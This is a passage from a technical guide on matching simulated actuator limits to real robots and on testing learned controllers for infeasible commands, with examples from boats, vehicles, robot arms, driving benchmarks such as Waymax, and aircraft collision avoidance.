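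In each trial, the boat had to pass over a target. The 15 targets were at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres and at five bearings between 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right. The target positions came from software rather than the boat's camera, so that detection errors would not affect the comparison. A trial succeeded if the boat came within 0.15 metres of the target on its first approach. The team repeated the set under 14 conditions, for 210 trials in Gazebo and 210 on the water. Two conditions used the controller trained without the limiter, and the other twelve used the one trained with it, mostly with added difficulties such as a weakened thruster, an off-centre payload or noisy target positions.

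These are five of the field results:

| Condition on the water | Successes | Effort per metre | Excess turning | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiter in training, no disturbance | 15 of 15 | 32.9 | 10° | 0.04 m |
| Limiter in training, position data 100 ms late | 15 of 15 | 32.9 | 12° | 0.04 m |
| Limiter in training, right thruster's command halved | 14 of 15 | 53.1 | 18° | 0.08 m |
| No limiter in training | 11 of 15 | 64.4 | 123° | 0.12 m |
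| No limiter in training, position data 100 ms late | 9 of 15 | 64.0 | 118° | 0.15 m |

Without the limiter in training, success fell from 100% to 73%, effort roughly doubled, and the boat's excess turning (its rotation beyond the initial turn toward the target) was about twelve times as large.

At ten commands a second, the limiter lets the thruster's input change by only about 0.1 per command. If the controller alternates between +1 and −1 at every step, the input goes up by 0.1 and then down by 0.1, so a commanded swing of 2 becomes an actual swing of 0.1, or 5% of what was commanded. Holding each extreme for half a second gives a swing of 0.5, and the controller must hold each for 2 seconds to get the full range. After a command to reverse from full ahead, the thruster keeps pushing forward for another second.

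This also affects how to interpret the energy result, because the study calculates effort, in arbitrary units, from the commands rather than from the current the motors drew. A controller that alternates between extremes scores the maximum effort while the thrusters do very little, so although the calculated effort doubled, the boat's electricity use may have risen by less.

The delay in position data did almost no harm on its own. It lasted 100 milliseconds, which is one command at this rate, whereas a full thruster reversal takes twenty. Across the twelve conditions that used the controller trained with the limiter, the boat missed only one target in 180 field trials, although some of those conditions weakened a thruster far more than the 10% covered in training. A weakened thruster still pushes in the commanded direction, but a rate-limited one can push the wrong way for a second, which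 is much harder for a controller to correct if its training didn't include this.

With 15 trials per condition, the success rates are imprecise. If two equally reliable controllers had four failures in their 30 trials, all four would belong to the same controller about 10% of the time. The drop from 11 successes to 9 with late position data is even weaker evidence. The excess turning is much more convincing because it was large both in the field and in Gazebo, where it was 127 degrees. The turning in Gazebo could therefore have revealed the fault before anyone launched the boat, although the success rate there, still 14 out of 15, would not have.

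The more serious limitation is that the team tested only one trained network of each kind. They trained with five random seeds and saw similar learning curves, but used one seed for all the trials. Another network trained without the limiter might have oscillated less or more.

### Vehicles trained as if they could stop at once

In *DOBB*, the assumption of an instant response caused far more failures. *DOBB* simulates ten vehicles that have to reach their goals without hitting one another. A controller trained on the assumption that vehicles respond instantly to speed and heading commands failed in 1.8% of scenarios when that assumption held. When the simulation limited acceleration, turning and their rates of change, the same controller failed in more than 80%, through collisions or by running out of time. These two test environments differed only in how they modeled the actuators, so sensor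 noise and differences between vehicles can't explain the increase.

Stopping distance shows the size of the error. A vehicle at 2 m/s that can brake at 3 m/s² needs $v^2/(2a)$, or 0.67 metres, to stop, and a response latency of 0.05 seconds adds another 0.1 metres. Training penalised this controller for coming close to another vehicle only when the gap was below 0.2 metres. That may be enough for a vehicle that stops instantly, but one with these limits would need to start braking much earlier.

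Controllers trained with realistic limits also did badly when the limits were removed. One of them failed in 54% of scenarios with instant actuators, compared with 11% to 13% in the three environments with limits. Nearly all the failures with instant actuators were timeouts, in which the vehicles avoided collisions but did not all arrive. Each controller was trained three times and tested on 500 scenarios, so the finding doesn't depend on a single training run. It has not been tested on real vehicles.

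### When the simulator is weaker than the machine

An assumed envelope can also be too small, in which case the controller never learns to use part of what the platform can do. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (Li, Bhimwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-wheeled robot that climbs steps with help from two tilting propellers. The simulator limited the servos that tilt the propellers to 2 rad/s, while the real ones reach 10 rad/s. It also limited total thrust to about half the robot's weight, while the real propellers produced 1.16 times the weight on the bench, enough to lift the robot off the ground.

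Li and colleagues kept the trained controller, slowed the real servos to the simulated rate, and remapped the propeller commands to bring the thrust closer to that in simulation. The robot then climbed two 6 cm steps in eight of ten trials. Slowing the servos increased the time needed to tilt a propeller from upright to 45 degrees from 0.08 to 0.39 seconds. In simulation, thrust rose toward its limit whenever the robot crossed a step, which suggests that more thrust might have helped on taller steps. Li and colleagues list retraining with matching actuator models as future work, so nobody knows how much capability the robot lost to the mismatch.

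Engineers can slow a machine down to match its simulator, but they can't speed it up beyond its limits. If they are unsure of a limit, they will therefore usually do better to underestimate it than to overestimate it. Underestimating can still cause problems, such as the timeouts in *DOBB*, and a platform that responds more strongly than the controller expects can overshoot.

### When a large difference does little harm

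The robotic fish had errors in both directions. Maloney and colleagues identified its motor properly only after they had already deployed the controller. These are some of their values:

| Motor parameter | Assumed in training | Identified afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Position gain | 800 | 5.41 |
| Rotor inertia (kg·m²) | 0.001 | 0.0113 |
| Joint damping (N·m·s/rad) | 0 | 0.48 |
| Largest torque (N·m) | 1.0 | 2.3 |
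| Delay (ms) | 0 | about 14 |

This is a very poor result for an audit, but the controller still worked fairly well. The fish came within 5 cm of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed runs and within 20 cm in 13. The team attributes the transfer to the controller setting the frequency and shape of a smooth tail rhythm instead of commanding the motor's angle directly. The measured tail beat was only 1.3 Hz.

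A slow rhythm helps keep commands within the motor's top speed. A sine wave with amplitude $A$ and frequency $f$ has a peak speed of $2\pi f A$. The real motor reaches about 5 rad/s, so it can follow an amplitude of 35 degrees at 1.3 Hz but only 4.6 degrees at 10 Hz. A controller that commands slow strokes may therefore never reach the limit that the simulator got wrong, but a fast flutter would reach it constantly. The experiment doesn't confirm this explanation, because the team never ran an unrestricted controller on the real fish. Still, it makes sense to prioritize the audit rows whose limits the controller's commands approach.

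### Correcting the simulator

The most direct repair is to put the measured limits into the simulator and train again. For the invented thruster, one line of simulation code is enough. With a physics step of $h$, a delay of $m = d/h$ steps, time constant $T$ and rate limit $r$, the thrust $y$ follows the command $u$ as

$$y_{k+1} = y_k + h\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{u_{k-m}-y_k}{T},\; -r,\; r\right)$$

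If the physics step is 0.005 seconds, the delay is 10 steps and the thrust can change by at most 0.01 per step. Updating the thruster only once per command, every 0.1 seconds, would be too coarse to represent a delay of 0.05 seconds. The engineer can check the code by repeating the full reversal in simulation. The thrust should be at −0.40 after 0.35 seconds, as it was when measured.

The simulation should also keep the parts in the same order as on the boat. The boat's limiter acts on the command before it reaches the motor, so the simulated limiter should too. For software filters, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends matching the filter's cutoff frequency, order, sample rate and position in the signal path, then checking the complete loop, because a matched filter doesn't reproduce the sensors or the rest of the actuator.

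*DRL-Based Pose Control for Double-Ackermann Robots Under Actuation Uncertainties* gives a measure of the benefit. The task was to move a four-wheeled robot to a target position and heading. The authors trained in a simple simulator, PyBullet, and tested in Gazebo, where the manufacturer's own low-level control software drives the simulated robot:

| Acceleration limits on the steering in training | PyBullet, within 15 cm | Gazebo, within 15 cm | PyBullet, within 10 cm | Gazebo, within 10 cm |
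|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 100% | 45% | 98% | 25% |
| Yes | 96% | 92% | 78% | 69% |

Adding the limits lowered scores in the training simulator, most sharply at the stricter tolerance, so a team that picks controllers by training score would pick the wrong one. The corrected controller ran on the real robot without further tuning, but the success rates in the table all come from simulation.

This repair requires time for measurements and a new round of training. Computation may be the smaller part, since one training run took about an hour for the four-wheeled robot and ten minutes for the boat. The measurements take longer, and as *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* notes, a team has to repeat them when it replaces an actuator or the actuator degrades.

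If no simple equation fits, a learned model can supply the correction. *Contact-UAN* (2026) adds such a model to the simulator of a humanoid robot. It tests the method on altered simulators that stand in for the real robot, with one, two or three steps of extra delay and progressively larger errors in damping, friction and rotor inertia. Five minutes of data from an altered simulator were enough to train one correction model. A learned correction is less useful for an audit because it doesn't identify which limit was wrong, and it may be unreliable for motions not in the data.

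### Varying the limits in training

A measured limit is never exact, and it drifts as batteries drain and parts wear. Many teams therefore draw a new value for each training episode, a method called domain randomisation. The measurement record contains a sensible range. The thruster's rate limit was 2.0 per second with an uncertainty of 0.1 and a margin of 0.2, so training could vary it from 1.7 to 2.3. The delay would vary from 0.03 to 0.07 seconds by the same rule. Li and colleagues similarly varied the thrust of each propeller on their climbing robot by 20% either way and the extra delay of the wheels from 40 to 80 milliseconds.

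Varying an assumed limit can easily miss the true value if the range is centered on the wrong one. Varying their thrust limit by 20% around half the robot's weight gives at most 0.6 of the weight, still far below the measured 1.16.

Varying the wrong parameter doesn't help much either. The boat's two controllers differed only in the limiter, so both presumably trained with variation in thruster strength, and one still oscillated. In *DOBB*, once training included basic actuator limits, varying those limits between vehicles and adding sensor noise reduced failures by less than 2 percentage points.

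A controller that has to work across a wide range of actuator speeds needs more training and tends to be cautious with every actuator. Measuring first keeps the range narrow, which is a good reason not to treat randomisation as a substitute for measurement.

### Letting the controller see commands, responses and limits

A controller can adapt to a varying limit only if its inputs contain evidence of that limit, such as recent commands and the responses to them. For example, if the controller commanded full thrust half a second ago and the boat has barely accelerated, the thruster is probably slow or weak.

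It is less clear how much history a controller needs. The output of the boat's limiter depends on many earlier commands. Recording the full 2 seconds would take 20 commands per thruster, or 40 inputs, for a network that has only eight. Batista and colleagues supplied just the latest command for each thruster, along with the boat's speed and turn rate, and that was enough when training included the limiter. If the engineer can read the limiter's output directly, one number per thruster would replace the whole history.

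Another option is to give the controller the limits themselves. *DOBB* compared two controllers trained in the same environment. One had to infer the limits from experience, while the other received numerical values for acceleration, turn rate, latency and sensor uncertainty. In environments with limited actuators, which were within the range of training, the controller given the values failed in 4% to 6% of scenarios and the other in 10% to 11%. But when the actuators responded instantly, which was outside that range, the controller given the values failed in 22.5% of scenarios on average, and its results varied widely between training runs. The other still failed in about 10%.

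The paper's own method computes a rectangle around each vehicle that covers the space it needs to stop, given its limits, and trains the controller to keep these rectangles apart. It failed in 1.7% to 4.5% of scenarios across all four environments. However, the rectangles grow when position estimates are poor, and vehicles ran out of time more often when the estimates were very noisy. Any version of this approach also requires accurate values for the platform's current limits, so a value that was right on a full battery can cause the controller to make errors on an empty one.

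### Making the actuator match the simulator

When retraining is impractical, for instance because one controller has to run on several robots, the engineer can instead change the low-level motor control so that each joint responds as the simulated joint did. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* tested this on a seven-joint arm reaching for targets. The hand strayed from its simulated path by an average of 3.7 cm with the servos' factory controller and 0.26 cm with the new method. However, a hand-tuned PD controller reduced the error to 0.47 cm, so most of the improvement on this task came from replacing the factory controller. Each comparison used five trials.

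The method moves the work from the simulator to the motor drivers, which someone has to retune for each type of actuator. It also needs access to the motor current, which may not be available in a closed system like the boat's microcontroller. If a limit is set in closed firmware, as the boat's 2-second reversal is, the training envelope would have to change instead.

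## Testing the controller's outputs for infeasible commands

After the engineer has corrected the simulator and retrained the network, it can still output infeasible commands in states that were rare in training, so the next step is to check its outputs against the measured limits. This requires a log of every command and the platform's state at that moment.

### Checking one command

A command's size must not exceed the limit for the platform's current state, and its change from the previous command must not exceed what the rate limit allows in one control step. For the invented thruster, the measurement record shows a maximum thrust of 0.92 on a full battery and 0.77 at 20% charge. A command of 0.85 is within the limit on a full battery but exceeds it at 20% charge, so the log must include the battery charge as well. The thruster's rate limit of 1.7 per second allows a change of 0.17 per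 command at ten commands a second. If the previous command was infeasible, the engineer should measure the change from the thrust the actuator had actually reached.

For a car, the state-dependent limit is usually on curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the turn. At low speed the steering geometry sets it. *Self-Supervised Path Planning in Unstructured Environments via Global-Guided Differentiable Hard Constraint Projection* (2026) uses $\kappa_{\max} = \tan(\delta_{\max})/L$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest steering angle and $L$ the distance between the axles. At higher speed the limit comes from the sideways acceleration, which equals $v^2\kappa$. *FeaXDrive* (2026), a method for planning a car's path, combines the two:

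$$|\kappa| \le \min\left(0.166,\ \frac{6}{v^2}\right)$$

The first limit (per metre) comes from the 6.0-metre turning radius of the Chrysler Pacifica that recorded the test data. The second assumes that the car can sustain a sideways acceleration of at most 6 m/s², which is optimistic on a wet road. Above about 6 m/s, the second limit is the stricter one. At 20 m/s it allows a curvature of only 0.015 per metre, or a radius of 67 metres.

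Checks like these are easy to get wrong by a constant factor. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a ship simulator, inherited a turning statistic that uses the heading change per time step instead of the usual heading rate. Its time step is 10 seconds, so the values are ten times too large if read as curvature. Running the check on a command known to be infeasible, and on one just inside the limit, should expose such errors.

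### Checking a sequence

A sequence of commands can be infeasible even if each command passes when checked alone. Suppose a driving controller outputs a short plan of positions for the car to reach at half-second intervals. The car is moving at 10 m/s, and the plan puts it 5, 10, 12 and 12 metres ahead. No position is more than 5 metres from the one before, which the car can cover in half a second at its present speed. But the plan implies speeds of 10, 10, 4 and 0 m/s, so the car would have to lose 6 m/s in half a second, a deceleration of 12 m/s², when it can manage only 6 m/s². From the 10-metre position, the car needs $v^2/(2a)$, or 8.3 metres, to stop, but the plan allows only 2 metres. If the brakes have a delay and a time constant that add up to 0.15 seconds, the car needs another 1.5 metres.

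The check must also cover what the platform can still do after the command. Take a robot joint that moves at 3 rad/s, can decelerate at 20 rad/s² and is 0.25 radians from its mechanical end stop. It needs 0.225 radians to stop. A command to hold its speed for another 0.02 seconds is within every limit, but it leaves only 0.19 radians, so no later command can keep the joint off the end stop. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in vision-language-action models, which are robot controllers that take camera images and a written instruction. A move that is acceptable on its own can leave the model no safe way to finish the task. The paper's method accounts for possible continuations when choosing a move, and it reduced the accumulated safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5% in six simulated settings. Those costs concern safety rather than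 the machine's limits, but the same reasoning applies to both.

Smooth commands can fail this test too. In *ActionGround* (Chandra, Thareja and colleagues, 2026), several vision-language-action models placed objects with a simulated arm. The models approached the target at nearly full speed and overshot where the task required sub-centimetre accuracy. This was a qualitative observation, without a count. Commands change very little during a steady approach at full speed, so a check on changes alone would pass them. Averaging successive commands didn't solve the problem, and it lowered the success rate of all three models that output one command at a time.

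The engineer should run these checks on the commands that the platform receives, which may outnumber the controller's outputs. In *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?* (2025), the controller predicts 16 commands, and the control system executes the first eight and fills the gaps between them with straight lines. The in-between commands may violate a constraint that the predictions satisfy, and the study evaluates only the predictions. This can happen with curved constraints, such as one that keeps two arms in a fixed position relative to each other, but not with fixed upper and lower limits, because every value between two allowed values is also allowed.

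### What to log and what to report

The log must contain the network's raw output, before any clipping. Here is an invented second of operation for the thruster on a full battery, with software that clips commands at 0.92:

| Time (s) | Raw output | After clipping | Limits broken by the raw output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | None |
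| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.92 | Size and change |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 0.92 | Size and change |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.92 | Size and change |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.92 | Size |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.80 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.70 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |

The clipped column passes both checks on every line, so a test that reads only that column would find nothing. From the raw column, the engineer can calculate five measures:

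| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Share outside the limits | Commands that fail any check, divided by all commands | 40% |
| Largest excess | Greatest amount by which a command exceeds a limit | 0.38 in size, 0.21 in change |
| Share of time in saturation | Time at the limit, divided by total time | 40% |
| Longest run in saturation | Longest unbroken time at the limit | 0.4 s |
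| Shortfall | Requested minus achieved motion, divided by requested | 7.5% |

The excess in change is measured from the previous clipped command, and the shortfall compares the sums of the two columns, 8.25 and 7.63. Both assume that the thruster followed the clipped command perfectly. A real test should calculate them from the measured response, which also includes the delay and lag. The longest run matters because four saturated commands in a row leave the controller without any extra thrust for 0.4 seconds, while four scattered over a minute do little harm.

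Measured motion can't replace the raw log, because a robot can stay within its limits even when its commands exceed them. *CS-Pi* (2026) describes a method for correcting the commands that a learned controller sends to a Franka robot arm. In the hardware tests, no joint exceeded its speed limit in any of 130,361 readings, and the fastest reached 77% of it, because the arm's low-level controller follows only part of each commanded step. But in stretches where the method had found an acceptable output from the network itself, 0.08% of the commanded joint speeds were too high. The rate was 2.0% where the method fell back on projection, which replaces a command with a nearby one that meets its constraints. The two rates aren't quite comparable, since the fallback handles the hardest cases. However, projection covers joint positions and collisions but not speeds, so it can fix one violation and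 cause another. On an arm that followed its commands more closely, the same outputs could reach the speed limit.

Published tests report these measures in different units. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports the share of episode time spent over each limit. A controller trained without the paper's soft constraints (limits that training discourages it from exceeding) was over the knee torque limit 13.92% of the time, compared with 0.006% for the one trained with them. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* reports an average of 10.04 violations per second on a real robot, mostly of torque limits. Converting that to a share of checks requires the number of checks per second. For 12 joints, the share would be 0.08% if each joint were checked 1,000 times a second, but 1.7% if each were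 checked 50 times a second.

A controller can complete its task despite a high saturation figure. Wang and colleagues report the rotor saturation rate of a simulated drone that presses a button with its arm. When the learned controller commanded a target for the drone's hand, the rotors were saturated 5.55% of the time and the drone succeeded in 73.3% of attempts. When it commanded the drone's body and arm joints separately, saturation rose to 16.59% and success fell to 56.7%. With a different low-level controller, the same change raised saturation from 6.43% to 20.85%, but success stayed at 83.3%. A high success rate also doesn't rule out infeasible commands. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) scores controllers on both the peak and the duration of their torque and joint-limit violations. An earlier method got the robot up about as often as the paper's own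 method, but scored so much worse on violations that the paper considers its commands unsafe for a real robot.

### The kinematic infeasibility measure in Waymax

Driving research has a ready-made feasibility check. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023), in *Waymax*, a simulator that replays recorded traffic, estimate the acceleration and curvature that a car would need to get from one state to the next, 0.1 seconds later:

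$$a = \frac{v' - v}{\Delta t}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\theta' - \theta}{v\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\Delta t^2}$$

Here $v$ and $\theta$ are the speed and heading before the step, and $v'$ and $\theta'$ are those after it. The measure flags the step if the acceleration exceeds 6 m/s² or the curvature exceeds 0.3 per metre, in either direction. Fu and colleagues set these limits at roughly the largest values in recordings of the self-driving car, rounded up. The limits therefore reflect what that car did on ordinary roads, which may differ from what it can do.

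These are the shares of episodes with at least one flagged step:

| What drove the car | Form of the command | Episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded drive | Change in position and heading | 4.33% |
| Network trained to imitate drivers | Change in position and heading, any value | 0.18% |
| Network trained to imitate drivers | Change in position and heading, from a fixed grid | 66.25% |
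| Network trained to imitate drivers | Acceleration and curvature | 0% |

A real car drove the recorded paths, so the 4.33% is probably measurement noise. If one recorded position is off by 3 centimetres, the speeds computed just before and after it are off by 0.3 m/s in opposite directions. That difference of 0.6 m/s within 0.1 seconds looks like an acceleration of 6 m/s². Rounding probably explains the 66.25% in the same way. If neighbouring grid values are more than 6 centimetres apart, switching from one to the next is a violation. We can't infer anything about the network from the zero in the last row, because the simulator accepts only accelerations and curvatures within its limits.

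Noise grows with each further derivative. The same 3-centimetre error produces an apparent jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of up to 90 m/s³. *V-Max* (2025), a training framework built on Waymax, dropped jerk from its comfort measure because the computed values were unrealistic. Computed curvature is also sensitive to noise at low speed. A car moving at 0.1 m/s covers 1 centimetre per step, so a heading error of 0.2 degrees can push its computed curvature above 0.3 per metre. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses Waymax's limits but sets the curvature to zero below 0.6 m/s.

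They also count steps instead of episodes, and apply the measure to the simulated traffic around the test car. Replayed recordings exceed the curvature limit in 2.51% of steps. Among the learned traffic models, the rate ranges from 0.18% to 14.29% for curvature and from 0.01% to 10.87% for acceleration. These numbers can't be compared with the Waymax table, partly because a low rate per step can mean a much higher rate per episode. If 0.16% of steps violated a limit independently of one another, about 12% of 80-step episodes would contain a violation.

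*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) uses the original measure on controllers that learned by driving among copies of themselves. Two new controllers were flagged in 0.10% of episodes, and an earlier one, Gigaflow, in 0.14%. All three were flagged far less often than the recorded human driving, at 4.33%, as one would expect if noise caused the human figure. Although the two new controllers were flagged less often than Gigaflow, they collided and left the road more often.

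The measure's main weakness is that its curvature limit ignores speed. A curvature of 0.3 means a radius of 3.3 metres, which is tighter than the Pacifica can turn at any speed. At 20 m/s, it would require a sideways acceleration of 120 m/s², about twelve times gravity, but would still pass. The measure also doesn't limit changes in acceleration, and *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) points out that the command grids of common driving simulators permit a switch from full braking to full throttle within one step.

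*FeaXDrive*'s speed-dependent curvature limit revealed violations that a standard benchmark missed. Two existing planners with a perfect comfort score on that benchmark exceeded the limit in 8.59% and 8.05% of scenes. After further training to raise its benchmark score, the second planner exceeded the limit in 15.5% of scenes. Similar training raised *FeaXDrive*'s own violation rate from 0.88% to 5.79%. When the reward included a feasibility term, the rate rose only to 2.40%, but the benchmark score was about half a point lower. An engineer should therefore repeat the feasibility test after every round of training, even if the controller's scores have improved. Some of these violations may be artefacts, though, because 826 of the 1,380 violations in the paper's baseline planner occurred below 2 m/s, where small position errors distort the curvature most.

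### Choosing the test states

Recorded operation is the easiest source of test states. The engineer feeds logged sensor readings to the controller and checks its outputs. The states are real and occur in realistic proportions, but few are near the platform's limits. They also depend on who or what was driving, and a new controller will take the platform into other states. Zhang and colleagues measured a related effect in traffic models trained on recordings. When the SMART model controlled the whole scene, its vehicles caused 0.0125 collisions with the test car per scenario. When the test car departed from the recording and SMART controlled only the other vehicles, the figure was 0.1419, about eleven times as high.

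The engineer can cover the limits by drawing states at random from the whole performance envelope, with extra samples near its edges, such as top speed on a low battery. Each combination has to be physically possible, and inputs such as the previous command have to match the rest of the state. The simplest way to ensure this is to run the simulator for a few seconds before each test. To estimate the rate of violations in operation, the engineer has to weight the rate in each region by the share of time the platform spends there. Suppose half the samples come from near the edges, where 2% of commands are infeasible, and half from elsewhere, where 0.01% are. About 1% of the commands in the whole sample are then infeasible. If the platform spends only 5% of its time near the edges, the rate in operation is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.01%, or about 0.11%.

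A search looks for the worst state directly. It starts somewhere, changes the state a little in whichever direction increases the excess over the limit, and repeats. This finds rare violations much faster than random sampling, but it can stop too early. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, where relu replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$h_1 = \text{relu}(2x+1), \qquad h_2 = \text{relu}(-x+0.5), \qquad u = 1.5\,h_1 + h_2$$

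The controller's largest output is 4.5, at $x = 1$. A search that starts below −0.5 moves left, because the output rises in that direction, and stops at $x = -1$, where the output is only 1.5. If the limit were 4, it would miss the violation. These starting points make up a quarter of the input range, so a search needs to be run from many starting points, and even then, finding no violation doesn't prove that there isn't one.

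### How much a clean test supports

Suppose the controller completes $n$ independent runs without a violation. If the true probability of a violation per run is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.1%, so a fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day could still have one violation a day. To support a rate below one in a million, the engineer would need about 3 million clean runs. A single violation in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

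The lunar robot's main controller had no falls, excessive impacts or non-foot contacts in 5,000 episodes, which supports a failure rate below 0.06% per episode. *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (2026) reports no violations of position, velocity or acceleration limits in 300 trials. Those trials alone support only a violation rate below 1%, although the paper also offers a formal guarantee. The result doesn't cover every limit, since the paper lists joint limit violations among the main causes of its failed tasks.

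The formula requires independent runs, and successive commands are not independent. The 130,361 readings in *CS-Pi* come from seven joints, so they cover only 18,623 moments, and neighbouring moments within a run are nearly identical. The readings therefore don't support a rate as low as 0.002%, and $n$ should be closer to the number of separate runs.

The bound also applies only to the conditions that the engineer sampled, in the proportions sampled. Three thousand runs on a full battery don't support any claim about an empty one. If the engineer finds a violation and retrains the controller, the count restarts at zero, preferably with new test states.

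### Proving a limit for every input

A finite number of runs can't cover every input, but for some networks the engineer can calculate an output bound that holds for all of them. The simplest method, called interval bounds, passes a range of inputs through the network one layer at a time. Suppose the small network above has an output limit of 5. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $2x+1$ lies between −1 and 3, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 3. Similarly, $-x+0.5$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1.5. The output is then at most 1.5 × 3 + 1.5 = 6. Because this bound is above 5, it can't show that the network stays within the limit, even though the true maximum does.

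The bound is too high because it adds the largest $h_1$, which occurs at $x = 1$, to the largest $h_2$, which occurs at $x = -1$. Splitting the input range at 0 removes most of the error:

| Input range | Largest $h_1$ | Largest $h_2$ | Bound on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0 to 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 5 |

The output is therefore at most 5 for every input in the range, which proves that the limit holds. Splitting the right half again at 0.5 brings the bound down to 4.5, the true maximum.

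*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes two tools for larger networks. ReluVal combines splitting the input range with bounds that track how each unit depends on the inputs, so it loses less accuracy at each layer. Reluplex treats the network as a set of equations and searches for an input that satisfies both the equations and any constraints the engineer adds. If the engineer adds the constraint that the output exceeds its limit, and no such input exists, the limit holds. The paper's networks advise pilots on how to avoid other aircraft. For vertical manoeuvres, nine networks totalling 103 kilobytes replace a 1.22-gigabyte table and choose the same advice as the table 94.9% of the time. The 5.1% disagreement is a good reason to want a proof, since a simulation may never reach the states in which the network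 goes wrong.

A limit that depends on the aircraft's state requires its own slices. With the bank limit of 25 degrees, the aircraft from the first section can turn at 1.82 degrees per second at 280 knots and 1.70 at 300. The engineer has to prove that the output never exceeds 1.70 anywhere in the slice between those speeds. That proof fails if the controller commands 1.8 at 280 knots, which is within the limit at that speed, so the slice has to be narrower. For the limit on changes between commands, the network has to take the previous command as an input, and the proof bounds the difference between that command and the output.

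The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. The boat's network has eight inputs, so halving the range of each gives 256 pieces, and cutting each into ten gives 100 million. The tools save work by splitting only where the bound is too loose, but a humanoid's controller with hundreds of inputs is still much harder to check. A proof also covers only the input ranges it assumed and the exact network it analysed, so retraining invalidates it. It bounds only one output at a time, so Julian and Kochenderfer regard such properties as sanity checks. They add a model of the aircraft's motion to prove that the whole encounter stays safe.

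## Testing the whole system with a slower or weaker response

A proof about one output doesn't show what happens over the next twenty seconds, when the aircraft may turn late or too gently, the other aircraft moves, and the controller issues further commands in response to both. The outcome depends on this closed loop, so the engineer has to test the controller and platform together. One way is to keep the trained controller fixed and rerun the same scenarios, making the simulated platform respond a little more slowly or weakly each time, until safety fails. The engineer can then compare the response at which safety failed with the platform's measured response.

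### Degrading the response until safety fails

The first run should use an instant, exact response. If the controller fails even then, a better actuator won't help. The second run uses the measured limits. Later runs use responses slower or weaker than measured, because stopping at the measured limits would show that the platform passes but not by how much. All runs should start from the same states and use the same random seeds, so that any change in the outcome comes from the response.

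The aircraft from the first section makes a simple example. If it flies at speed $V$, waits for a delay $d$ and then turns at a rate $\omega$ (in radians per second), its sideways movement after time $t$ is

$$y = \frac{V}{\omega}\Big(1-\cos\big(\omega\,(t-d)\big)\Big)$$

An aircraft flying at 300 knots and turning at 3 degrees per second moves about 1,470 metres sideways in 20 seconds. At 1.7 degrees per second, the fastest turn a 25-degree bank allows at that speed, it moves about 890 metres. If this slower turn also starts 5 seconds late, the aircraft moves about 510 metres in the same 20 seconds.

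The delay reduces the distance so much because, for small turns, $y \approx \tfrac{1}{2}V\omega\,(t-d)^2$. The distance is proportional to the turn rate but grows with the square of the time left after the delay. A five-second delay takes up a quarter of the available time but removes 43% of the distance.

Suppose the aircraft must move at least 700 metres sideways to pass another one safely. These are the distances for a range of degraded responses:

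| Turn rate | No delay | Turn starts 2.5 s late | Turn starts 5 s late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0°/s | 1,470 m | 1,150 m | 860 m |
| 2.5°/s | 1,260 m | 980 m | 730 m |
| 2.0°/s | 1,030 m | 800 m | 590 m (fails) |
| 1.7°/s | 890 m | 690 m (fails) | 510 m (fails) |

In this table, lowering only the turn rate causes no failure, and neither does only adding delay to a turn at 3 degrees per second. Engineers therefore need to test limits in combination as well as one at a time. The aircraft can start its turn up to 6.6 seconds late at 3 degrees per second, but only 2.3 seconds late at 1.7. At the lower rate, an autopilot that starts the turn within 1.5 seconds in the worst measured case has 0.8 seconds to spare. A remote pilot who needs 5 seconds to approve the turn would be at least 2.7 seconds too late.

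The formula covers a single uninterrupted turn, so only a full simulation can show whether a late response changes what the controller commands next. In the simulation, the controller keeps receiving the aircraft's actual state and may react to the delay by, for example, commanding a turn in the opposite direction.

### ACAS Xu and the response it expects

Aircraft collision avoidance has been the subject of many such studies. ACAS Xu is a system that advises the remote pilot of an uncrewed aircraft how to avoid other traffic. Its advice comes from a large table, which its developers computed by dynamic programming. Each entry is a score $Q(s,a)$ for giving advisory $a$ in encounter state $s$, which includes the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. In the form that Julian and Kochenderfer give, the computation starts with every score at zero and repeatedly applies

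$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

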